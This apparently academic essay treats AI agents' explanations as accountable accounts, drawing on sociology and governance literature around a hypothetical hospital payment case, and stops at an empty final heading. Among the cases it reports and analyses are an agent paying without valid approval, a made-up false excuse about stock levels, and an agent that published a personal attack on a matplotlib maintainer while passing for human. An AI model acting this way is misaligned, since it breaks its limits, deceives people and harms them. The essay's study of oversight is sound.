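# Designing AI explanations of conduct as socially accountable accounts

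## What an account is, and how it differs from an explanation

In sociology, an account is a statement that answers for conduct that someone has questioned or could question. A clerk gives an account when a manager asks why the wrong bill went out. A guest who arrives an hour late often gives one before the host has complained. An explanation is a statement of why something happened, whether or not anyone's conduct is in question.

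The difference matters for AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps and act on their own, for instance by paying invoices or changing records. When an agent does something it should not have done, the people affected tend to want to know whether it broke a rule and who accepts responsibility, as well as how it happened. They may also want to object. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people, have mostly studied how systems produce those outputs.

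The word "account" has two histories. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, trace one to auditors who checked a steward's books against clear standards of accuracy. The other goes back to ancient Athens, where elected officials had to justify their conduct before a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. An agent that pays bills needs a record like the steward's, meaning stored evidence of what it saw, considered and did. Because a record alone doesn't justify the agent's conduct, it also needs to give a statement that people can question and judge, as the Athenian officials did. People need the record to check whether that statement is true.

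### Scott and Lyman's definition

The sociological term comes from Scott and Lyman's *Accounts* (1968), which defines an account as "a statement made by a social actor to explain unanticipated or untoward behavior". The behaviour may be the speaker's own or someone else's, and either the speaker or another person may prompt the account. Scott and Lyman include the unspoken accounts that people give themselves when they question their own behaviour, but they focus on talk, especially face to face.

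People give an account in response to a question that carries a judgement, which Scott and Lyman call a "valuative inquiry". Routine conduct does not prompt such questions. Scott and Lyman observe that in 1960s America nobody normally asked a married couple why they kept house and raised children, although the same question might well come up among the Nayar of Malabar. An American who asked it would be taken for a joker or someone unwell. The need for an account therefore depends on what the audience already expects, and an untoward act is one that breaks an expectation the audience was entitled to hold. Few such expectations have settled yet for software that spends money, which is one reason its designers cannot rely on common sense alone to decide when it should give an account.

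Scott and Lyman distinguish accounts from explanations, which they define as statements about events in which no untoward action is at issue and the answer has no serious consequences for the relationship between the people talking. They add that much of what is true of accounts is also true of explanations. The distinction depends on the situation, not the wording. "A signal failed outside the station" is an explanation when a railway enthusiast asks about a delay, and an account when the train company writes it to a passenger who missed a funeral because of it.

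Scott and Lyman divide accounts into two broad kinds, justifications and excuses, and illustrate both with a soldier who has killed in combat. In a justification, the speaker accepts responsibility for the act but denies that it was wrong in the circumstances. The soldier might admit the killing but deny that it was immoral, because the dead belonged to an enemy group and so "deserved" their fate. In an excuse, the speaker admits that the act was wrong but denies full responsibility for it, as the soldier would by pleading orders that a soldier has to obey. The soldier could give either account of the same facts. Each kind also has subtypes, such as the plea of accident among the excuses.

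The distinction between justifications and excuses is still in use. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to the people who oversee AI agents. They have a duty to answer for what happened, and are exposed to blame only if they can neither justify nor excuse it. This order fits the sociology well, because an account is a chance to settle the matter before anyone resorts to a sanction.

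Poulson, Carter and Crowley (2017), in *Cooperative Accounts*, argue that an offender and a reproacher often build an account together. They object to studies in which the offender offers an account and the reproacher then evaluates it. In one of their examples, a hunter in Virginia drags a deer into the road near a game wardens' checkpoint without the tag that the law requires. A warden suggests an excuse by remarking, in a friendly way, that the first thing to remember is to tag the deer. The hunter takes the hint and says that it was getting warm, the drag was long, the meat might have gone to waste, and the tag had slipped the hunter's mind. The warden lets the hunter keep the deer but still writes the citation. Poulson and colleagues also report a finding by Cody and McLaughlin that police officers who suggested a justification while writing a speeding ticket ("Looks like you're in a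 hurry") were likely to get one back. An AI agent that its developers have trained to be agreeable might take up such a hint as readily as the hunter did, so whoever judges its account needs to see how the questioner worded the question.

### Where the idea came from

Scott and Lyman credit the sociologist C. Wright Mills as one of the first to use the notion. In 1940 Mills proposed that sociologists stop treating motives as hidden causes of action inside a person and study them as vocabularies, the stocks of phrases that people in a given situation accept as reasons. On this view, a sociologist would study where "I did it for the children" is accepted as a reason, and by whom. Whether it actually moved the speaker is a separate question, which sociologists largely stopped asking. *Reexamining Mills on Motive* (1991) attributes sociology's neglect of motive to this shift from the older study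 of subjective meaning to the study of motive talk. It also argues that Mills's own programme, which was about vocabularies more than talk, has never been tried.

Relying on a theory of acceptable reasons is a problem for AI agents. Such a theory can help a designer write accounts that people find satisfying, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasons given are the real ones. An account is faithful only if it reports the factors that produced the conduct.

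Scott and Lyman took the distinction between excuses and justifications from the philosopher J. L. Austin, whose lecture "A Plea for Excuses" (1956) looked closely at how people talk themselves out of blame. Philosophers still disagree about how the two differ. Baron's *Excuses, Excuses* draws on Austin and everyday life, and starts from what excuses and justifications share, which is that both clear a person of blame. Diplomatic immunity does not, because it keeps a diplomat out of court without settling whether they were at fault. A contract term that shields a software vendor from liability works the same way, so it is not an account.

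Erving Goffman treated an account as one part of a larger exchange. After a possible offence, people make a series of moves that change the meaning of the act from offensive to acceptable, so that everybody can drop the issue. The blog post *Erving Goffman's Remedial Strategies* (2007), summarising his 1971 book, lists the moves available to the accused as an account, an apology and a request. Goffman's most useful idea for a designer is the "virtual offense", defined in *Remedial Work* as the worst reading of the act that those present can imagine. He thinks people shape their moves to deal with that reading. The late guest who talks about traffic is trying to counter the thought that the dinner did not matter. The theory also includes a "virtual offender", the person most likely to look at fault, and a "virtual claimant", the person whose claims the act seems to have infringed.

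Scott and Lyman's "account" is easy to confuse with "accountable" as Harold Garfinkel used it. Garfinkel founded ethnomethodology, the study of the everyday methods by which people make sense of what they and others are doing. *Holding AI to Account* (2022) describes these methods as the practical common sense through which people make their activities visibly "accountable, organized and recognisable". Conduct can be accountable in this sense even when nobody has done anything wrong. A driver who signals before turning makes the turn accountable, but would give an account in Scott and Lyman's sense only after cutting somebody off.

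Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2020), in *Accounts, Accountability and Agency for Safe and Ethical AI*, apply Garfinkel's sense of accounts to machines. They use Graham Button and Paul Dourish's definition of accounts as "computational representations which systems continuously offer of their own behaviour and activity". They study breast screening in the UK, where two radiologists read each set of images. The first adds a short comment to a shared form, and the second can see it and add another, so each can follow how the other interpreted the images. An early computer-aided tool marked suspicious areas without giving reasons, so the radiologists supplied their own. One had often seen it mark what looked like artefacts along the edge of the film, and so discounted those markers. Procter and colleagues write that such explanations were sometimes useful but could also be unreliable and misleading.

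Jayyusi (2025), in *Accounts*, uses the word even more broadly, to include stories, reports, chronicles and narrations. The narrower sense is the one that fits an agent called to answer for something, but Garfinkel's sense also matters in practice. If a system displays what it is doing as it works, people can compare its later account with what it displayed.

### What explainable AI took, and what it left out

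When researchers in explainable AI turned to the social sciences, they came back mostly with findings about explanation. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, out of a worry that engineers were relying on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. He drew four findings from them:

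- Explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, and the unstated alternative (Miller calls it the foil) decides which answer is relevant.
- People select. They pick one or two causes out of a possibly endless number, with predictable biases, and hardly ever expect the complete cause.
- Causes satisfy people better than probabilities or statistical generalisations do.
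- Explanations are social, a transfer of knowledge in something like a conversation, which the explainer fits to what the other person seems to believe already.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, measured the field against this list and found that most of its methods did something else. They built simplified models that approximate a complex system near one decision. An expert who knows where the approximation breaks down can use such a model well; a layperson may take it for the truth about the whole system. As an alternative they point to counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. In the version by Wachter and colleagues that they describe, the computer solves

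$$\arg\min_{c}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(c)-T)^2+d(c,x)$$

where *x* is the original input, *c* the altered input it is looking for, *f* the system's response, *T* the response someone would have preferred, and *d* the distance between the two inputs. The weight *λ* makes it costly to miss *T*. The answer is the nearest case that would have come out the other way, say the income at which a bank would have granted the loan.

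This is contrastive and selective, and a person can act on it. But no term in the formula stands for a rule, so the computation is the same whether the decision followed the rules or broke them. Much of explainable AI also leaves out norms, although the research it borrowed from discusses them. Miller's review covers norms and morals, and Mittelstadt and colleagues note that violating a norm can make an event look abnormal and so prompt people to ask about it. In that research, norms help predict when people will want an explanation, but they are not the standard for judging it.

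Mittelstadt and colleagues wrote that justification held an "uneasy position" in the field, and that very little work connected a system's interpretability with anyone's ability to contest its decisions. One of the few definitions they found treats a justification as an answer to why we should believe a prediction is correct. A justification in Scott and Lyman's sense instead concerns whether an act was permissible, and an agent whose predictions are all correct can still act impermissibly.

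*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that methods that explain a prediction after the fact still show people only which inputs influenced it, not whether it respects any normative constraint or who is responsible for it. The paper proposes a different architecture, built from the start around structured reasoning that people can inspect. This would help people check whether a prediction respects a norm, but it would not by itself give anyone the standing to ask for an account.

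*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites Jürgen Habermas's contrast between a justification that someone works out alone, addressed to nobody in particular, and one addressed to the people affected, who can contest it. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) argues that accountability requires a forum, a body that can request information from the agent, discuss it and impose a sanction, and finds that too much of today's AI is not accountable to one. Cranefield and Oren adopt a similar sequence of information, debate and judgment. A typical explanation provides information and may help in the debate, but it leaves out the accusation that started the exchange, the norm behind the accusation, and who is entitled to judge.

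### One payment, explained and accounted for

A hypothetical case illustrates the omission. A hospital uses an AI agent for purchasing and requires a second approval for any payment above 10,000 euros. The agent pays a 12,000-euro invoice for a ward's supplies after reading a status that showed the second approval as given. That status was three days old, and its date was displayed. The approver had withdrawn the approval the day before the payment. The ward had two days of stock left, but the agent checked the stock only after paying.

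An informative explanation, written to Miller's findings, could run like this:

> The agent paid the invoice instead of holding it because the status it read showed that the second approval had been given. That status was three days old, and the approver had since withdrawn the approval.

It is a good explanation. It has a foil (holding the invoice), it picks out the cause that made the difference, and it is short enough to start a conversation. An engineer could begin repairs from it. An account of the same act has more to do:

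> The agent paid 12,000 euros without a valid second approval. The hospital requires one for payments above 10,000 euros, so the payment broke the rule and should not have been made. The status the agent read still showed an approval that the approver had withdrawn the day before, and the agent did not know of the withdrawal. But the status was three days old and displayed its date. The agent was responsible for acting on that date and failed to do so. The ward had two days of stock left, but the agent checked this only after paying, so it was not a reason for the payment. The hospital can inspect the status as the agent read it and the times of the payment and the stock check, and it can dispute any part of this statement.

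The second statement adds four things:

- The norm broken. In the explanation the approval is an input with a wrong value. In the account it is a requirement, with a threshold, that the payment violated.
- A position on responsibility. The account denies that the agent knew of the withdrawal and accepts that the agent should have acted on the date. It is a partial excuse, and a thin one.
- The grounds for that position: what the agent read, how old it was, and what was on display at the time.
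- An opening for challenge. The hospital learns which evidence it can inspect, and that it may disagree.

The sentence about the stock belongs in the account but not in the explanation, since a check made after the payment cannot have caused the payment. That the ward was two days from running out is the most sympathetic fact in the case, and anyone defending the agent would be tempted to argue that the patients' needs justified setting the rule aside. But the agent checked the stock only after paying, so the shortage cannot have been its reason. Since the hospital is likely to think of the stock sooner or later, it is better for the account to mention it and state when the agent looked.

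Goffman's worst possible reading of an act is a useful check on both texts. Here it might be that the agent treats approval limits as optional, or that someone used the agent to push through a purchase the approver had just stopped. The explanation addresses neither suspicion. In the account, the agent answers the first by naming the limit and admitting the breach. The account cannot settle the second, because an agent's statement about itself is poor evidence on that point, so the hospital would have to check the record.

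The account also refers to "the agent" in the third person. This wording cannot settle whether a program can accept responsibility, or whether the hospital or a vendor has to accept it on the program's behalf.

### Are all explanations accounts?

The philosopher Kareem Khalifa argues in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts* that explanations are themselves a kind of account, in science as well as in everyday life. Khalifa would therefore reject, or at least redraw, the line between accounts and explanations.

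The argument begins with an example in which John leaves the dishes unwashed and a roommate, Tim, reproaches him. In Khalifa's terms, Tim takes John to be committed to doing the dishes and not entitled to leave them. John can concede both points. He can offer an excuse, that he was too busy, or a justification, that the roommates had agreed he need only wash up every other week. He can also refuse to recognise that he broke any norm, which will probably make Tim angrier.

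Khalifa then finds the same structure in astronomy. Copernicus held that the Earth moves. Critics replied that the stars should then show parallax, a shift in their apparent position, but they seemed fixed. The critics therefore took Copernicus to be committed to the claim that the stars are fixed rather than in parallax, and not entitled to it. He answered that the stars only appear fixed, which scaled back his commitment much as an excuse would. He added that they are far more distant than anyone had supposed, which entitled him to the remaining commitment, as a justification would. In general, a demand for an explanation of *p* rather than *q* is a reproach. The person asking accepts *p*, rejects *q*, and takes the other person to be relying on the claim "*p* rather than *q*" without being entitled to it, when some theory that was a live option at the time would have led one to expect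 *q*.

Studies that Mittelstadt and colleagues cite suggest that people tend to ask why when something strikes them as abnormal or inappropriate, so a why-question is seldom neutral. Khalifa's model also covers explanations that cite no cause. For example, if you throw a bundle of sticks in the air and freeze the scene, more of them will lie near the horizontal than near the vertical, because a stick has more ways of being horizontal.

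The difficulty is that some requests for explanation do not seem to involve a reproach. Khalifa's opening examples of things people seek to explain include why the sky is blue, and a child who asks this does not doubt anybody's right to call it blue. Khalifa allows one person to take both sides of the exchange, so perhaps the child is reproaching itself for holding beliefs that do not fit together. But this reading keeps little of the social function that accounts have in the literature Khalifa draws on, which is to protect a person's standing when someone questions their conduct.

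Even if Khalifa is right, explanations still differ from other accounts. On this view, explanations are the accounts that concern one kind of act, using a claim as a premise in reasoning. Paying an invoice is another kind of act, governed by other norms. Suppose an engineer who assumed that the status field updates at once asks why it showed an approval rather than a withdrawal. The engineer learns that the value was three days old and gives up the assumption. Suppose the hospital's finance office then asks why the agent paid the invoice instead of holding it. If the answer is inadequate, somebody has broken a rule in handling the hospital's money and may owe a remedy: a correction, compensation, a sanction, or a change that prevents the next such payment.

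The practical test for telling an account from an explanation is what happens if the listener rejects the answer. The engineer's question and the finance office's have nearly the same wording, and the first can turn into the second during a meeting, so a system that sorted requests by phrasing would get many of them wrong.

Khalifa also asks what makes an explanation succeed, and the answer applies to accounts of conduct too. An explanation is dialectically adequate if the person who asked accepts it. Khalifa considers this too weak, since an astrologer will accept astrology. An explanation is objectively adequate if its claims are true and its inferences reliable. This standard is so strict that Copernicus fails it, because he believed orbits are circular. Communal adequacy falls between the two. It requires that the explanation would survive the objections of a community that has places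 for criticism, public standards for it, a habit of responding to it, and a suitable spread of intellectual authority.

Suppose the purchasing agent had told the ward's manager that it paid because supplies were running low. This false statement might well have satisfied the manager, which would have made it dialectically adequate. A colleague could have quickly shown it was false by comparing the time of the stock check with the time of the payment. Khalifa's middle standard also limits what critics may hold against an explainer. Copernicus would have been at fault for ignoring Ptolemy, but not for lacking evidence from the Hubble telescope. By the same reasoning, the hospital should not blame the agent for missing information that nobody could have had. But the agent could have known how old the approval status was, because the date was displayed when it read the status.

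## Deciding who answers for an AI agent's conduct, and to whom

A hospital that discovers an unauthorised payment of 12,000 euros could question the AI purchasing agent, the employee who supervises it, the department that deployed it, or the company that sold it. The agent will answer first, and its answer will probably be the best written. The value of that answer depends on what the hospital can do if it is unsatisfactory.

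That power is part of the standard definition of accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted to find out whether European officials were accountable at all, so the definition had to be strict enough that the answer could be no.

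The relationship usually runs through three phases. In the information phase, the actor tells the forum what it did and why. In the debate phase, the forum questions whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. In the judgment phase, the forum approves or condemns the conduct, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, separates being held to account from merely volunteering information. He uses "consequences" rather than "sanctions" so as to include bodies such as ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people redress.

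Several things that AI companies call accountability fail this test. A public dashboard of an agent's actions provides transparency, which helps a forum but does not create one. Spending limits set in advance are a form of control, and nobody has to justify anything when they work.

The definition also leaves open the standard by which the forum judges. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, warns that no theory of accountability can supply that standard, especially where norms are still emerging. A hospital that has never set a maximum age for an approval status will have to set one while judging the payment.

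### Who may demand an account

An actor may have to answer to several forums for the same act. Bovens counts at least five kinds for a public body: political (parliaments, voters), legal (courts), administrative (auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen), professional (peers and disciplinary tribunals) and social (clients and interest groups). They want different information and apply different criteria, so conduct that satisfies one may not satisfy another. For example, an auditor would ask whether the hospital's control on large payments works, while the approver would ask why withdrawing approval the day before had no effect.

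Lechterman traces many disputes about accountability to a confusion between two relationships. In one, someone who delegated a task checks how it went. In the other, someone who was wronged demands an answer under general moral or legal standards, whether or not they delegated anything. Lechterman takes an example from Grant and Keohane, in which the World Bank is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. An AI agent can easily end up in the same position, because its operator configures it and reads its logs, while the people it affects may not know whom to contact.

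Lechterman thinks accountability to the operator has to work first, because an agent that does not answer to its operator cannot realistically answer to anybody else. Designers therefore have a reason to build that accountability first, but this order does not make the operator's claim to an answer more important than other people's. A person's standing to ask for an answer also does not depend on whether a good one exists. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes a hypothetical research leader whose AI secretary keeps declining a student's requests for supervision. The student is entitled to an answer even if the leader cannot reconstruct what the agent weighed.

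### Letting the agent answer for itself

In the simplest design, the agent answers for its own conduct. It took the steps in question, is available at any hour, and can reply in ordinary language when someone complains.

Kun describes a school district in Houston that rated its teachers with a proprietary algorithm and used the ratings to decide dismissals and pay rises. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software produced the ratings. The teachers won in court about a decade after the district introduced the algorithm. An agent built on a language model is a real improvement on such systems because it can at least respond to a request and take part in a discussion. Kun points out that researchers have hardly studied the discussion phase, although it may be where people who delegated a task find out what they wanted from it.

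People can use the design without believing that software can be guilty. According to Lechterman, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue that an artificial agent, like an animal, lacks the mental states that responsibility requires. They think it can still be accountable, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it.

Modifying or deleting an AI agent is a poor sanction. If a hospital deletes its purchasing agent, the hospital loses a service, but as far as anyone can tell, the agent loses nothing it was trying to keep. Modifying the agent repairs it rather than punishing it. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) add that nobody can sue, fine or imprison an AI system, and that in their view it has no concept of punishment to learn from. One professor they interviewed compared the situation to a dog bite, where the injured person sues the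 dog's owner.

Answers can also be false. Kun compares some AI systems to the evil demon that Descartes feared, because bots on social media misrepresent who they are, what they are doing and why. An agent doesn't risk what a person would if a forum discovered the lie, so its fluency in the first two phases is worth less than it seems.

### Treating the agent as a proxy

A second design keeps the agent's statements but treats the reasons it gives as evidence about choices people made earlier: which data they trained it on, how they adjusted it afterwards, and what standing instructions they gave it. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) calls the AI system a "proxy actor". For an audit, the system takes the actor's place in Bovens's accountability relationship, but the paper does not claim that it is a moral agent or a legal person.

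Suppose the purchasing agent, asked about the 12,000 euros, replies that paying suppliers on time took priority. Under the proxy design, the hospital would look for where that priority came from rather than ask whether the agent was right to hold it. If the operator's instructions mention late-payment penalties but not stale approvals, the reply has led the hospital to somebody who can be questioned and, if necessary, disciplined. A log of the payment alone might never have prompted the search.

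In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen and colleagues report that training models on norm-breaking examples shifted the reasons they gave towards self-interest, and that the operator's instructions could suppress or bring out the same pattern. So the reasons an agent gives are partly shaped by what people did to it, but more than one party may have influenced them. A hospital that wants to trace those influences needs to know which version of the model was running and under which instructions.

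They also defend the design against the objection that the reasons may be invented after the fact. They argue that such reasons are still useful, because forums judge the explanation an actor offers and cannot see the actor's internal processes. This is the weakest step in their argument. A forum can start from a human's explanation partly because the human will suffer if it is false, whereas a proxy will not, and the people behind the proxy may benefit if the forum believes it. A forum would do better to treat the proxy's explanation as a lead to investigate.

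### Leaving the answering to people and organisations

In the third design, the agent supplies only records. Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022) argue for this in *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies* by separating three things an account can contain: a description of what happened (the system recommended insulin), a causal explanation of what produced an effect (the insulin lowered the patient's glucose), and a normative explanation of why the decision was right (simpler treatments had failed, and insulin was likely to preserve life). Technical methods help people describe what happened and approximate the causes. The people who developed or used the system have to give the normative explanation, and Porter and colleagues worry that these people may use technical output to avoid giving one.

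They also write that machines lack the capacity to explain. That was easier to say in 2022 than it is now, because current agents will offer all three kinds of statement on request, and some of those statements are good. But the argument does not depend on this claim. If the hospital's board asks why it was right to let a program pay large invoices based on a stored status, the agent is the wrong party to ask, because it made none of the choices in question.

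Assigning the duty to people raises the question of which people. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways in which forums deal with it:

- They hold the organisation to account as a single body.
- They start with the person at the top, who then calls subordinates to account.
- They pick any member and make that person answer for the whole.
- They judge each person on what that person contributed.

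Picking any member to answer for the agent's conduct is quick but seldom fair. Courts and auditors often hold the organisation responsible, so that they don't have to work out who did what. This also suits people outside the hospital, who cannot see which employee set up the agent. Inside the hospital, judging individual contributions is fairer, and it is feasible if the hospital has recorded who configured what.

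Porter and colleagues expect more people to owe explanations than to bear consequences. For example, an engineer may have to give evidence about an accident for which only the employer is liable. Conversely, under strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, the liable party need not justify its conduct.

### Being answerable without being to blame

Supervisors can understandably object that this design makes them answer for payments they never saw. An agent may handle dozens of items an hour, and no one can approve each of them without doing the agent's job.

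*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that an agent's supervisor answers for the supervision. Before the agent starts, the supervisor sets out what it is for, what it may do, what it should weigh and when it must ask. Afterwards, the supervisor reviews what the agent did and revises those terms. When something goes wrong, the supervisor has to justify the terms and the review, or excuse any shortcomings in them.

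A person is answerable, in this sense, if they are open to a demand for reasons, and blameworthy if they are a fitting target of resentment or reproach. A supervisor can be answerable without being blameworthy, and the paper holds that this is true even when the supervisor did everything right. It calls this strict moral answerability, by analogy with strict liability.

The philosopher David Shoemaker would disagree, because he holds that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody can respond to a harm they could not have foreseen. The paper's reply, which comes from Maximilian Kiener, one of its authors, is that someone who could not have foreseen a particular harm may still have had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that type. A supervisor who writes an agent's instructions has that opportunity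 each time they revise them.

The reply works well for risks that come with the role. Anyone who lets software spend money can guard against wrong payments in general, even without imagining a three-day-old status. The reply works less well when the type of harm is defined more broadly, because almost any harm belongs to some type that somebody could have guarded against. The paper limits answerability to harms that the supervisor's role required them to guard against, but that limit helps only if the role is clearly defined.

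It also divides failures between the supervisor and the provider of the system. The supervisor answers for incomplete instructions and careless review. The provider answers if the system could not take in adequate instructions, or took them in but did not follow them. Both may be fully answerable for the same harm, because one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's.

For the hospital, the paper's main gap is its scope. It deals with a single person supervising an agent and leaves aside supervision by an institution or by several people, which is the situation in most organisations that deploy agents. The paper also leaves open who must compensate whom.

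### When there is nobody to ask

All of this assumes that someone can be found to answer for the agent's conduct, and *No One to Blame* examines arrangements in which that assumption fails. Nguyen and colleagues drew 20 conditions of unaccountability from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and turned each into a diagnostic question. When they applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source system for running AI agents, they detected 17 of the 20 conditions.

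Their main example is an incident involving matplotlib, a widely used Python library. An OpenClaw agent proposed a change to the code, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. It passed for human on GitHub, X and its blog, and no one could identify its operator for over a week. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments supported the agent, mostly in discussions that linked directly to the agent's blog.

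In effect, this was the design in which the agent alone answers for its conduct. It could publish long explanations, and some readers accepted them, but the maintainer had no one to demand a retraction from, or an apology that would have consequences for whoever made it.

Nguyen and colleagues describe accountability under such conditions as unachievable "regardless of effort", meaning that no effort succeeds while the arrangement stays as it is. But some arrangements are easy to change. If the platforms had required every agent to display the name of a reachable operator, the maintainer would have known whom to ask on the first day. The count of 17 also calls for caution, since the team worked from three public sources and the conditions differ greatly in importance.

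One of the 20 conditions, which the study calls nominal responsibility, is worth checking for in any hospital. It occurs when a person is formally responsible for a system but has no authority over it. If a hospital names an employee as the agent's supervisor but the employee cannot change its instructions or stop it, the employee can do little more than apologise.

### Do agents that give reasons draw blame away from people?

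One objection to letting agents give accounts, even as proxies, is that people may blame the agent instead of the developers who deserve the blame. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that blame responds to the reasons on which somebody acted. A system that appears to state its reasons therefore appears to be something one can blame. People may also think it more capable and more intentional than a system that gives no reasons. Developers could deliberately design systems to deflect blame in this way.

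Three of the same researchers, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), tested part of the argument in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, which reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. In the first, 209 people read about Taylor, a software developer whose job application an AI system had rejected. The system either gave no reason, said that Taylor lacked experience, or said that it rejected Taylor for being a woman. Participants then rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and the company using it deserved.

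The explanation made no significant difference to how much participants blamed the system, but the sexist reason made them blame the developer and the company more. In the second study, 406 people read about a hospital's AI system that classed a woman with heart attack symptoms as non-critical. Developers again received the most blame when the system gave a sexist reason, and this time the reason also had a small effect on blame for the system. Participants blamed all three parties more when the patient died, especially the hospital.

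In these studies, a bad reason exposed the people behind the system to blame instead of shielding them, which is roughly what the proxy design is meant to achieve. This result does not fully answer the objection. The first study had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. Lima and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which users were blamed less when the machine explained its mistake. The systems in these studies also gave only one-line reasons, and none said "I should have checked the date, and I take responsibility", which is the kind of statement most likely to draw blame away from people.

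In one of their studies in *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found that blame on one party lowered blame on the other, whether the party was a person or a machine. People seem to treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided, though *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* may be right that responsibility is not. An agent that accepts fault warmly could therefore make its operator look better, and an operator looking for a scapegoat would have a motive to build it that way.

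In the second 2023 study, participants who mentioned the developer or the hospital when explaining their judgement of the system blamed the system less and the developer and hospital more. This is only a correlation, because nobody assigned participants to think about the humans. It would be easy to test whether an account that names the people who set up the agent shifts blame in the same way. Those people belong in the account anyway, because the forum needs to know whom to question.

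### Justifying the system instead of the act

The 2022 paper also objects that telling applicants what they could have changed makes it look as if they had control over the outcome, and so as if a refusal were partly their own doing. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk takes a similar worry much further and proposes that governments justify the whole system to the public instead of concentrating on single decisions. Officials would have to justify what the system aims at, how they built it to pursue that aim, which errors they chose to tolerate, and who gains and loses by it.

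Pamuk's best example is the algorithm that the British government used to predict A-level grades in 2020, when exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It relied on each school's past results and its ranking of students. Almost 40 per cent of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. A student who asked for an individual explanation might have been told that a higher ranking would have helped, which was true but useless. The public reacted instead to the government's own account of its choices, above all its wish to prevent grade inflation and preserve past averages. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department resigned, although on Pamuk's reading the algorithm was legal.

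Openness alone did not achieve this elsewhere. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that scores the risk of child maltreatment. The county published much of its data, commissioned outside evaluations and let a researcher observe its screening centre, but academics still disagree about whether the tool is biased. According to Pamuk, officials have never publicly justified the trade-offs to the families most affected.

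The proposal suits harms that appear only in a pattern of decisions. No single refusal by the research leader's AI secretary would seem improper, but together the refusals cut a student off from supervision. An operator who explained each refusal accurately but separately would never address that loss of supervision.

Pamuk's view fits the hospital's payment less well. Pamuk gives up on individual decisions partly because machine-learning systems weigh variables in ways that make no intuitive sense, but an agent that read an old status and acted on it is easy to understand. Pamuk also accepts checking conduct against existing rules where a system simply applies existing law to individual cases, and the hospital's rule on second approvals is similar to such a law, on a smaller scale. Someone harmed by one act usually wants an answer about that act, and a system that is justified overall can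 still have wronged them.

Whoever supervised the agent can account for the payment, but only the managers who decided to use an agent can justify the arrangement. They should expect to do so even if every error has a decent excuse. Pamuk concedes that none of this helps without an engaged audience and working channels for sanctioning officials. A hospital's auditors are more likely than its patients to provide both.

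### Remedies, and promises not to repeat

The remedy follows judgment. The consequences that Bovens and Porter and colleagues mention range from apologies and bad publicity to fines, court orders and dismissal. Designers can usefully sort these into four kinds by their effect, because an agent's part in each is different.

- Redress puts the particular wrong right, for instance by recovering the payment. An agent can do much of this work. It can draft the request to the supplier and correct the ledger. An agent that has just exceeded its authority should not reverse the payment on its own authority, though, so a person has to approve the step.
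- Compensation pays for a loss that nobody can undo. An agent owns nothing. If it transfers money to an injured party, the money is its operator's, and the operator is the one compensating.
- A sanction imposes a cost on a party because it did wrong. For the reasons given above, this has to fall on a person or an organisation.
- A guarantee of non-repetition is a change that makes the same wrong less likely to happen again. An agent can suggest one. Whether it can carry one out depends on what it remembers and what it has permission to alter.

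The last kind causes the most confusion because it is so easy to put into words. When an employee says "I will not do it again", the promise has some value because both the employee and the manager will remember it. An agent that keeps no memory between sessions starts the next one with the same model, instructions and tools. The promise remains only in the old session's transcript, which the agent will not read. If another stale approval turns up next week, every condition that led to the first bad payment will still be in place.

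An agent that does keep notes is somewhat better off, because a note such as "check the date of the approval" may help if the system loads it at the right moment and the agent acts on it. But attackers can tamper with an agent's stored memory, a risk covered in the OpenClaw analysis that Nguyen and colleagues drew on.

Either way, somebody has to change something, and Kun makes this the final step of the accountability process, calling it "updates to AI agent" and placing it after the sanction. Most descriptions of accountability leave this step out. Kun includes it because the purpose of holding anyone to account is to improve future conduct, and sanctions are only a means to that. The update can also come before a verdict. When outside researchers audited pymetrics, which screened job candidates by algorithm, they agreed to give the company 30 days to fix any problem before they published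 their findings.

An update can also fail to reach the agent. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* requires that revisions reach the running agent reliably, and soon enough that the next review does not examine conduct from before the change. Someone then has to check that the agent follows the revised instructions. A change outside the agent is often safer. For example, the payment system can refuse any sum above 10,000 euros without a live second approval, regardless of what the agent remembers.

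A guarantee worth having therefore comes from the operator and names the change:

> The payment system now checks the second approval at the moment of payment and blocks any payment above 10,000 euros that lacks one. The finance department made this change on Monday and tested it by submitting the same invoice with the approval withdrawn.

The forum can verify each part of that statement, but all it can verify about "I will be more careful" is that the agent wrote it.

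### Who answers for the hospital's payment

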